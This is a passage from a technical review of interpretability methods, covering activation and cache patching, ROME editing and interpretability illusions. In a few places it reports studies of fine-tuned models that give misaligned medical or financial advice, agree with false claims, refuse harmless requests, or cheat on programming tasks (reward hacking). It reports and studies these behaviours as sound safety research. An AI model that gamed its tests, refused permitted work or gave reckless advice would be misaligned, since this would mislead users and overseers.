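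Backup components are harder to find because disabling one in the intact model may do nothing. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) disable each candidate twice, before and after removing the components it might replace, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. When they removed the three name-mover heads of GPT-2 small, their method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure was 40 per cent when they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the method was not simply finding heads that matter more in any damaged model. Adding the heads it found to the circuit reduced a measure of the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. But researchers must already know which components to remove, so the method can extend a circuit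 but not find one from scratch.

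## When an effect does not identify the mechanism

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. Researchers can also make the opposite error and accept a wrong explanation because an intervention changed the output as they predicted. The intervention may have worked through a pathway that ordinary runs don't use, or the result may fit several incompatible explanations. A successful edit may also provide little evidence about where the model stored the information.

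### Swapping along a misleading direction

Suppose an activation has two entries, (d, m). The first, d, is 1 or −1 depending on the prompt, but later layers do not use it. They do use m, but m is 0 on every prompt. Swapping either entry between two runs therefore does not change the model's output.

Suppose a researcher replaces the component of (−1, 0) along (1, 1)/√2 with that of (1, 0). The component changes from −1/√2 to 1/√2, which adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1), so the activation becomes (0, 1). The output changes because m is now 1, a value it never takes on a real prompt, even though the two original activations differed only in d.

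Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They describe a direction like d as causally disconnected and one like m as dormant. Their own toy network has a third entry that does the real work. An input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second entry plus the third, so the network outputs x. The table shows swaps from the run with x = 1 into the run with x = −1:

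| Direction of the swap | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

The last two swaps have the same effect, but in ordinary runs only the third entry carries the input to the output.

MLPs have many disconnected directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on its output. Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction from the effect of swapping along it, can combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. To check for this, Makelov and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the learned direction and swap along what remains. If the effect largely disappears, it depended on the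 disconnected part.

They tried this on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where the S-inhibition heads produce a signal that steers the name movers away from one of the two name positions. Each pair of prompts had the same names in opposite orders, so swapping the position signal should make the model give the wrong name. They learned one direction in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage by which the swap reduced the logit difference, and the second is the percentage of prompts on which the model then gave the wrong name. A reduction above 100 means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

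| What the swap replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7, 4.2 | 140.7, 74.8 |
| Learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5, 0.2 | 127.5, 63.1 |
| Ignored part alone | 0, 0 | 13.9, 0.4 |
| Whole activation | −8, 0 | 123.6, 54.8 |

The residual stream direction passes the check, but most of the MLP direction's effect depends on the ignored part of that direction. Swapping the whole MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The check is less exact for the residual stream because later components together read every dimension of it, so the researchers counted a dimension as ignored if the queries of the three name mover heads did not depend on it.

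The test prompts used different names, objects and sentence templates from the training prompts, so the MLP direction was not just fitted to particular names. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. They expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream, whether or not they have any role in the task.

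### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that nothing forces useful information to stay out of the dimensions that the next matrix ignores, so a genuine representation will usually lie partly in those dimensions.

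They illustrate this with the toy network. Everyone agrees that (0, 0, 1) is a correct direction, but the output depends only on the combination (0, 2, 1), and the part of (0, 0, 1) that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this shorter vector moves the output from −1 to −0.6 instead of to 1. Only 20 per cent of the effect remains, so the correct direction fails the check. The misleading direction keeps 40 per cent by the same calculation.

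This counterexample depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remaining vector to length 1, and they say this would make the loss of effect larger. In the toy network, however, rescaling removes the loss. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so swapping that whole component transfers the whole output, whichever direction the researcher started with. With rescaling, the check therefore passes both the correct direction and the misleading one. The toy network is too simple to show whether the check works in a real model.

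Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. They repeated the search and got similar results. The model gave the predicted answer about 4 per cent of the time for the MLP and 70 per cent for the residual stream. They interpret 4 per cent as a failure to find anything in the MLP. The logit difference can fall by half without changing any answers, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of this size still matters, because several components often share a signal and three such effects together would change the answer.

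In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL that changed the answer to a factual prompt, such as from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of each direction or swapped the whole MLP activation. But they learned and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts, and shows only that a swap can make the model return the other prompt's answer.

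The two sides mostly agree on the measurements but disagree about how to describe them. In the toy network, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 2, swapping along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 2, and doing both leaves it unchanged. One could therefore say that the network contains two further signals about the input that always cancel. Wu and colleagues would consider this a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't rule out such cancellation in a real MLP, but find it hard to believe that it happens in every MLP between two communicating components, especially since random weights give the same result.

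Which description is better depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that the learned directions still let researchers predict and manipulate the output, which may be all they need. Someone investigating why a model misbehaves in ordinary use needs to know which route the model takes in ordinary runs, and a direction that works by activating a dormant route doesn't show that. The two camps also overlap, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the ICLR 2024 version of the original paper.

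Their practical advice is compatible. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all the information at a token position has to pass through, and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it. Wu and colleagues recommend learning the direction from many examples and testing it on other examples.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even without a dormant route, an experiment's results may be consistent with more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or it could check for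 (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately.

The search followed the two strategies that researchers use on larger models. One is to find a circuit and then interpret its parts. In this network, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. They averaged 535.8 interpretations each as sets of logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

One neuron can have two interpretations that both fit every input. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs outputs 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). A researcher who treats outputs above 0.5 as "true" will call it an OR gate, and one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will call it an AND gate.

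The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network by swapping activations and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The researchers tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching variables to neurons for which every swap gave the predicted output. These included matches for both algorithms, so the test did not identify which algorithm the network uses or where it is implemented.

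As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

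Some of these explanations may differ only trivially, for example if one circuit contains an extra connection that has no effect. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove such cases, but in these experiments it still left more than one candidate, and a slightly larger circuit could be the correct description of the network.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to language models, which have to fit far more varied data. The largest network tested learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The researchers could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

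### When the map can be any function

The match between an algorithm and a network also depends on how researchers are allowed to look for the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search only rotates the activations, so each variable has to lie along directions in activation space. The theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm is a correct summary of a network, doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any reversible function instead of a rotation. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network perfectly, under five assumptions:

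- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The indirect-object task shows why this is possible. Suppose the algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated. A sufficiently complicated function can map each activation to a pair made up of this variable and a code that identifies the exact prompt. The researcher then switches the variable to its opposite value and leaves the code unchanged. No real prompt produces the new pair, so the function's inverse can map it to any unused activation, including one that makes the model give the name the algorithm predicts.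 The switch then succeeds on every prompt, but only because the function itself contains the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also found such functions in practice by training reversible neural networks to act as the map. On the indirect-object task, they matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

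Flexible maps can also make it harder to tell where a computation happens. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of vectors are of the same kind, equal or unequal, rotations matched the intermediate comparisons well in the early layers but much less well in the third. With a flexible map, all three layers matched almost perfectly. One algorithm, which copies the first vector before computing the answer, scored only about 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained, so finding a map can be harder than proving that one exists.

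### Assumptions that make the test informative

Restricting the map to rotations gives the test a real chance of failing. In the 410-million-parameter model, rotations matched the algorithm well only as the model learned the task. But researchers then need an independent reason to think that the model represents the variable linearly, because the test assumes this. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even rotations can learn part of the task themselves.

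Another safeguard is to test the map on new content. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that researchers can learn it from a limited sample or that it will work on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map scored poorly, a problem that new prompts with the same names had not exposed. Running the search on a model with random weights is also a useful control, because if a map scores just as well there, its score is not evidence of what the trained model learned.

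*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal justification for leaving out any component. It also recommends combining several kinds of evidence. None of these requirements guarantees a single answer, but each can rule out explanations that a high score on swaps would allow. Researchers who don't meet them should claim only that the model behaves like the proposed algorithm under these swaps, given this kind of map, and not that they have found the model's algorithm. The same caution applies to refusal, where several directions can control the behaviour.

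### Editing a fact with ROME

Researchers often check a claim about location by editing the model there. After using causal tracing to link factual recall to MLPs in the middle layers, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact by altering the output matrix of a single MLP. They treat this matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key k, the activations of the MLP's neurons, into a value v, the vector that the MLP writes to the residual stream. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, the method works as follows:

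1. It runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the neurons' activations at the name's last token. This gives the key.
2. It uses gradient descent to find a value that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP wrote it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
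3. It changes W so that the key now produces the new value, with as little effect on other keys as possible.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

C measures how strongly the keys from ordinary text, sampled from Wikipedia, use each direction. Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, the key k is (1, 1) and the new value is (1, 3). If C is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, ordinary text uses the second entry of the key more heavily. The edited matrix W′ then has the rows (1, 0) and (1.6, 1.4), and it maps (1, 1) to (1, 3). The edit raises the second output by 1.6 for the key (1, 0) but by only 0.4 for (0, 1), so it changes the output less along the direction that ordinary text uses more.

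On a set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2 per cent of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8 per cent afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 per cent, so this score alone doesn't show that Meng and colleagues were right about how the model stores facts. They also wanted edits to carry over to paraphrases without changing unrelated facts. They took ROME's success as confirmation that middle MLPs are important for storing facts.

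### Tracing barely predicts where edits work

If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, editing that layer should work better than editing others. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, gets right. Tracing effects averaged over many facts are strongest in the early and middle layers, and ROME edits layer 6 by default. For individual facts, however, the strongest effect was often elsewhere, including in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20.

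The researchers used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of that answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer they tested except the last. Edits at layer 6 worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

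They then measured how much of the variation in scores each factor explained across all the layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent and the tracing effect 1.6 per cent. The two together explained 94.8 per cent, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points once the layer was known.

ROME succeeds so often that there is little variation left to predict within most layers, which could make any predictor look weak. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing also added little in settings where the layer explained far less of the variation. They tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer when noise had corrupted the subject. The choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in the task with the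 corrupted subject, which closely resembles causal tracing.

The result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts and other measures of edit success, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero. All the tests used short English prompts about simple facts, and no model had more than 6 billion parameters.

These findings undermine two common inferences. A successful edit at some layer does not confirm that the model stored the fact there, because edits at other layers work just as well. Researchers also cannot determine which layer to edit by tracing a particular fact. Tracing may still correctly identify which activations carry information during a run. Hase and colleagues note that tracing drew attention to the subject's last token, and that ROME works better on average there than at other tokens.

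These results are also partly compatible with the original theory. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, citing evidence that swapping layers has little effect on a model. This would explain why edits work at many middle layers, but not why they also work at layers 1 and 25. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and that only some happen to do so. But they find this puzzling, citing other evidence that rearranging layers does great damage.

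### Why edits may work in the wrong layer

The work on misleading subspaces offers another explanation. A rank-one edit adds (bᵀx)a to the MLP's output, where x is the neurons' activation and a and b are fixed vectors. Makelov and colleagues looked for a vector v such that subtracting (vᵀx)v from the activation would have nearly the same effect. This subtraction changes the output by −(vᵀx)Wv, where W is the MLP's output matrix, so Wv has to point along a, and −vᵀx has to vary from prompt to prompt as bᵀx does. Adding a component to v that W maps to zero leaves Wv unchanged, so they could choose that component to match the variation in bᵀx.

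In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the resulting interventions closely matched ROME's edits. When the researchers removed the part of v that W maps to zero, the edit scores all fell below 0.1 per cent. They conclude that a ROME edit can work by activating a dormant route through an MLP, even if that MLP had no role in recalling the fact. This comparison starts from ROME's edits, so it avoids the objection about directions learned from single pairs of facts. But it shows only that an equivalent intervention depends on that part of v, and Wu and colleagues would not accept this dependence as a sign that something is wrong.

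An edit can use a dormant route and still serve its purpose, which is to change the model. The dormant route is a problem only when researchers treat the edit as evidence of how the original model worked. To choose where to edit, they can measure editing success at each layer directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) did this by testing ROME on 2,000 facts across the layers of Mamba-2.8b, a language model that is not a transformer, and Pythia-2.8b, which is one. One reason it gives for doing so is that the places patching identifies are not necessarily the best ones to edit.

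## Patching between a base model and its fine-tuned version

ROME changes one matrix that a researcher has chosen in advance, whereas fine-tuning usually changes many weights. To trace the effect of those changes, researchers can use cross-model patching, in which they run both versions of the model on the same text and copy activations from one to the other. Ordinary activation patching instead copies activations between runs of the same model on different prompts.

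### What each direction tests

Suppose developers fine-tune a model to answer in German, whatever the language of the question. Copying an activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model corresponds to denoising, and tests whether that activation is enough to make the base model answer in German. Copying the base model's activation into the fine-tuned model corresponds to noising, and tests whether the fine-tuned model still answers in German without its own activation.

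When both models run on the same prompt, researchers don't need to construct a corrupted prompt, and the token positions line up automatically. But it is harder to isolate a single difference. In ordinary patching, researchers can choose a second prompt that differs from the first by one name, while two versions of a model differ in everything that fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning a model on German also made it terser, one patch may transfer both changes.

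Cross-model patching also assumes that the two models encode information in compatible ways. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, rotating the whole residual stream turned a head's output from (0, 2) into (−2, 0) without changing the model's behaviour. If fine-tuning only rotated the stream in this way, copying (−2, 0) into the base model, which still reads the stream with the vector (1, 2), would change the head's contribution to the logit difference from 4 to −2. The patch would seem to reveal an important difference between two models that behave identically.

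Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models often encode information similarly, but researchers can't assume this. A patch that transfers the expected behaviour is some evidence that the encodings are compatible. If the patch fails, the activation may be irrelevant to the behaviour, or the receiving model may be unable to use it. A mixture of the two models' activations can also be off-distribution for the receiving model.

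### The same circuit after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used cross-model patching to study why training on arithmetic makes a model better at keeping track of objects. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes in sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", then end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the" for the model to complete. Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14 per cent of the time.

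They first used path patching to find a circuit in Llama-7B. It contained 90 attention heads, or 72 after they removed those that contributed little. The heads form four groups:

1. Structure readers act where the label "F" first appears and collect information from that part of the text.
2. Position detectors act at the "F" in the question and work out where the right object is in the text.
3. Position transmitters carry this position to the last token.
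4. Value fetchers use it to attend to "apple" and copy the word to the output.

The model therefore finds the object mainly by its position. To test this, the researchers patched the position heads from a prompt asking about the third box into one asking about the first. The model then tended to name the third object in the prompt it was answering. The researchers could not establish by patching what the structure readers do, so they named them after their attention patterns.

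They then tested the 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, replacing the output of every other head with its average. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | 72 heads alone | Circuit as a share of full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Not fine-tuned | 66 | 66 | 100 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67 | 65 | 97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 | 89 |
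| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82 | 72 | 88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. In the two arithmetic models, the 72 heads alone did better than the full Llama-7B. However, the heads and all the MLPs kept their fine-tuned weights in this test, so the result shows that the same heads still account for much of the fine-tuned models' performance, but not that they work exactly as before.

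Prakash and colleagues also searched for circuits in the arithmetic models directly. Those circuits had 175 heads and included nearly all of the original 72. Each group of heads had the same function as in Llama-7B, so fine-tuning seems to have added heads to an existing mechanism.

To find which step had improved, the researchers ran Goat-7B and Llama-7B on the same prompts and copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat-7B into Llama-7B, then did the same with FLoat-7B. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised it substantially. These results suggest that the models' encodings were still compatible, which the researchers had not been sure of.

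The value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their outputs include the benefit of any improvement in the earlier steps. The patch could therefore have worked even if fine-tuning had not changed the value fetchers' own weights. The smaller gain from patching the position transmitters suggests that at least part of the improvement happens earlier. The patched heads also came from the larger circuits, so they included some that play no part in Llama-7B's circuit. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both the additional heads and better encoding by the original ones contribute, and they note that they studied only one task.

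### Swapping the KV cache

The box task needs only one correct token, whereas answering in German or giving reckless advice affects a whole answer. For such behaviours, researchers can ask whether the fine-tuned weights change how the model processes the prompt, how it writes the answer, or both.

A model that writes one token at a time normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. This store is the KV cache. In a transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through their keys and values. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, therefore copied the cache from a fine-tuned model into its base model, and from the base model into the fine-tuned one. They tested three extents of patching:

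1. All of the prompt except the last token. The receiving model processes that token itself and then writes the answer.
2. The whole prompt. Both models process the last prompt token. The receiving model chooses the first word of the answer, but the cache keeps the other model's keys and values for the prompt.
3. The prompt and the answer. Both models process every token, and the receiving model still chooses each new one, but the keys and values it reads for earlier tokens all come from the other model.

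The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B. Most layers of Qwen3.5 use a different form of attention, which summarises earlier tokens in a state of fixed size, so the researchers copied that state instead. They fine-tuned each model separately on 12 behaviours, using LoRA:

| Kind of behaviour | What the fine-tuned model learned |
|---|---|
| Conventions | Answering in German, writing in lower case, refusing harmless requests, reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer |
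| Dispositions | Misalignment from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports, and agreeing with false claims about geography |
| Capabilities | Extracting records in the JSON format, turning requests into a formal structure, converting Georgian or Hungarian spelling into pronunciation |

The three misalignment tasks concern emergent misalignment, where training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area can make it act misaligned in many others (OpenAI, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, 2025). For each behaviour, Loos and Eberle used 43 to 150 test prompts and sampled 20 answers to each.

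Most results followed one of four patterns:

| Behaviour | Fine-tuned cache in the base model | Base cache in the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Most conventions and dispositions | The behaviour appears | It mostly disappears |
| Step-by-step reasoning in Llama | The behaviour appears | It persists |
| Misalignment in the Qwen models, without the last prompt token | The behaviour does not appear | It disappears |
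| Capabilities | The behaviour mostly does not appear | It mostly persists |

Patching more of the cache tended to have a larger effect. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave clearly misaligned answers 7.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the base model. Patching in the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer raised the base model's rate to 4.8 per cent, two thirds of the fine-tuned model's rate.

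Every group had partial exceptions. Lower-case writing reached only about 48 per cent in the base version of Qwen2.5, and agreement with false claims depended on patching more of the cache. The pronunciation tasks partly transferred. Llama's step-by-step reasoning was also a special case because the base model already did it fairly often.

When a behaviour transfers with the cache, the fine-tuned weights have most of their effect while the model processes the prompt. The model computes a new cache for each text, so the cache doesn't store the behaviour permanently. Loos and Eberle suggest that this kind of fine-tuning acts like learned steering that activates something the base model can already do. Consistent with this, they could produce all four conventions about as well by prompting alone.

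The capabilities may have failed to transfer because the base model couldn't use the cache to do something new without the fine-tuned weights. Other researchers have trained caches specifically to carry reasoning skills and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning, so the failure reflects ordinary fine-tuning rather than a limit on what a cache can hold.

### Incoherent answers

To check whether patching had damaged the models, Loos and Eberle searched the answers to all 12 tasks for repeated text. They also had a language model rate the coherence of answers in the tasks on the conventions and on agreement with false claims. Average coherence was between 97 and 99 out of 100.

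The main exception was the task of turning requests into a formal structure. When the fine-tuned models used the base model's cache for both prompt and answer, they got stuck repeating labels or brackets in 17 per cent of answers for Qwen2.5, 34 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for Qwen3.5. These loops caused part of the drop in performance on this task, so the drop is poor evidence that the models normally keep the skill in the cache.

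### The tokens that matter most

Loos and Eberle also extended the patch one token at a time. At each step they measured how far the receiving model's next-token probabilities were from those of the two original models. If D_base is the average KL divergence from the base model and D_fine is the divergence from the fine-tuned one, the score is

s = D_base / (D_base + D_fine).

A score of 0 means that the probabilities match the base model's, and 1 means they match the fine-tuned model's. With D_base = 0.3 and D_fine = 0.1, the score is 0.75. Divergences of 3 and 1 would also give 0.75, so the score alone doesn't show whether a patch has moved the model far from both. The score also measures probabilities along a fixed text instead of the behaviour itself, although the researchers found that it generally agreed with the behavioural tests.

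For several behaviours in Qwen2.5, the score changed quickly within the system prompt, the standing instructions before the user's request. The largest changes came at fixed tokens of the chat template and at the model's name. The user's words usually made little difference. The template tokens between the request and the answer then caused another shift, moderate for most conventions and large for the dispositions. The last prompt token was especially important, which is why leaving it out of the patch mattered so much for misalignment.

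Qwen3.5 has no default system prompt, and almost all of the shift happened in the template tokens just before the answer. For conventions and dispositions, patching everything up to the end of the user's request gave the base model a score of only 0.02 to 0.17.

The template tokens are the same in every training example, so fine-tuning could reduce the loss by changing what the model computes at these few positions, which every answer token can attend to. This may explain how training on medical questions affects answers to unrelated ones, since both kinds of prompt contain the same template.

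### How the learning rate changes the result

How much a behaviour depends on the cache can vary with how developers train it. Loos and Eberle varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for Qwen2.5 models that learned to answer in German. They patched every prompt token except the last.

With LoRA, the fine-tuned cache made the base model answer in German 78 to 97 per cent of the time at every learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. When the fine-tuned model received the base cache, it stopped answering in German at learning rates up to 10⁻⁵, the rate used in the main experiments, but still answered in German 64 per cent of the time at 10⁻⁴ and 86 per cent at 2 × 10⁻⁴. At these higher rates, either the fine-tuned cache or the fine-tuned weights generating the answer could produce German.

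Full fine-tuning had a similar effect to LoRA at a learning rate about eight times higher. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the fully fine-tuned model still answered in German 97 per cent of the time when given the base model's cache, while the base model answered in German only 21 per cent of the time when given the fine-tuned model's cache. At that rate, the behaviour depended mostly on which model generated the answer rather than on which model's cache it used.

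Full fine-tuning also changed the misalignment results. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the fully fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 5 to 8 per cent of the time, but base models given their prompt caches did so at most 1 per cent of the time. The finding that the prompt cache transfers misalignment therefore applies most clearly to LoRA training with small steps. An investigator who doesn't know how a model was trained needs to test that model directly. The experiments covered only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

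### Prompts, personas and how widely a behaviour spreads

An earlier study of emergent misalignment proposed the "piggyback hypothesis" that misalignment learned on narrow data spreads to unrelated questions through the fixed tokens around them. As Loos and Eberle describe it, the researchers replaced the misaligned models' cache with the base model's at every position before the user's question, which restored aligned behaviour. The same patch restored long answers in a model that had learned to write short ones. Keeping the keys and values at template positions close to the base model's during training also reduced the unwanted spread.

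That study copied activations only from the base model into the fine-tuned one. Its results show that the fine-tuned models relied on their altered processing of those early tokens, but they don't show that this processing was enough to cause misalignment. In the Qwen models that Loos and Eberle tested, it wasn't enough when the patch left out the last prompt token.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask why some behaviours appear only under the system prompt used in training while others spread to other contexts. They propose that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training in a context close to the default persona should change that persona and so affect behaviour widely, while training in a more distant context should have a narrower effect.

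One study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each combination of four behaviours and 15 system prompts, producing 120 models. The behaviours included sycophancy and mentioning goblins. Each model's narrowness was the rate of the behaviour under its training prompt minus the average rate under other prompts. For example, one Qwen model trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so 56.0 per cent of the time under that prompt and an average of 39.4 per cent under others, so its narrowness was 16.6 points.

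To represent each persona before training, the researchers averaged the activations at the last input token over 10,000 web texts. The further a prompt's average was from the default prompt's, the more narrowly the behaviour tended to spread. The correlation varied between behaviours, with a mean of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

Zhao and colleagues then patched the base model's residual stream into the fine-tuned models, one layer at a time. They patched either the system prompt and the start of the user's turn, or the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. For goblin mentions, patching the earlier tokens greatly reduced narrow behaviours but not the broad one learned under the "helpful assistant" prompt, which depended more on the later tokens. The trend was similar for reward hacking, although the later tokens mattered more for most models.

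A patch at one layer is weaker than a cache patch, because the fine-tuned weights in later layers still process the patched positions and may restore some of the behaviour. A small effect from patching a group of tokens therefore doesn't show that those tokens are unimportant. Zhao and colleagues say only that the earlier positions may carry local personas and the later ones may carry the default persona.

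They found further support by changing the personas before training. They trained a model to respond to web texts under one system prompt as it would with no system prompt, which moved that prompt's persona closer to the default. When they afterwards taught the model a behaviour under that prompt, the behaviour spread more widely in all nine cases tested. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but the extra training may have changed more than the distance between personas.

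A related experiment trained a Qwen model on programming problems while penalising changes to its behaviour under the default prompt. Without the penalty, the model cheated in 42 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the system prompt. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2 per cent and kept most of the improvement in accuracy.

### Patching layers after preference training

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared layers instead of token positions. It used Llama-3.2-1B, its instruction-tuned version, and 80 pairs of responses, each with one response that people had preferred to the other. Each model's score was the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Copying one layer's activations from the tuned model into the base model increased this score most in the middle layers, particularly layer 8. Copying activations from the base model into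 the tuned model had little effect.

Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localised in the middle layers and that information about it flows in one direction. But the results may differ between patching directions simply because the tuned model's later layers can rebuild the preference after a patch at layer 8.

The reported lack of effect in the last layers is also puzzling, because replacing the residual stream that late should transfer nearly all of the difference between the models. If the effect there is small, the two models should barely differ on this score, and the larger effect at layer 8 would be larger than the difference it is supposed to explain.

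The paper is also inconsistent. It attributes the tuned model to supervised fine-tuning in one place and to direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses, in another. It reports that four directions reproduce nearly the whole effect, but gives their share of the variance as about 15 per cent in the text and 98.6 per cent in a table. The study covers only one pair of models and 80 prompts, so it is weak evidence about where preference training generally has its effect.

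### Where a change takes effect and where training stored it

Even a reliable patch can't show which weights training changed. Suppose that a neuron in the base model outputs 1, and a later head doubles it to give an output of 2. Fine-tuning changes only the neuron, which now outputs 3, so the head outputs 6. A researcher could copy either the activation or the weights of each component into the base model:

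| Copied into the base model | Neuron | Head | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Head's activation | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Head's weights | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron's activation | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Neuron's weights | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Copying the head's activation from one model to the other transfers the whole change, even though the head has the same weights in both. The head carries the effect of a change that training made in the neuron. The value fetchers in Goat-7B may be a similar case.

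Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, make this comparison in real models. They run the base model on a prompt after replacing the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron with those from an instruction-tuned version. They then measure how similar the residual stream at a chosen layer is to a direction, found beforehand, that represents following the instruction. They use this measure instead of scoring a single token because many instructions affect a whole answer. They normalise the effect as in activation patching, so if the similarity is 0.2 in the base model and 0.7 in the tuned model, a component that raises it from 0.2 to 0.3 closes a fifth of the gap.

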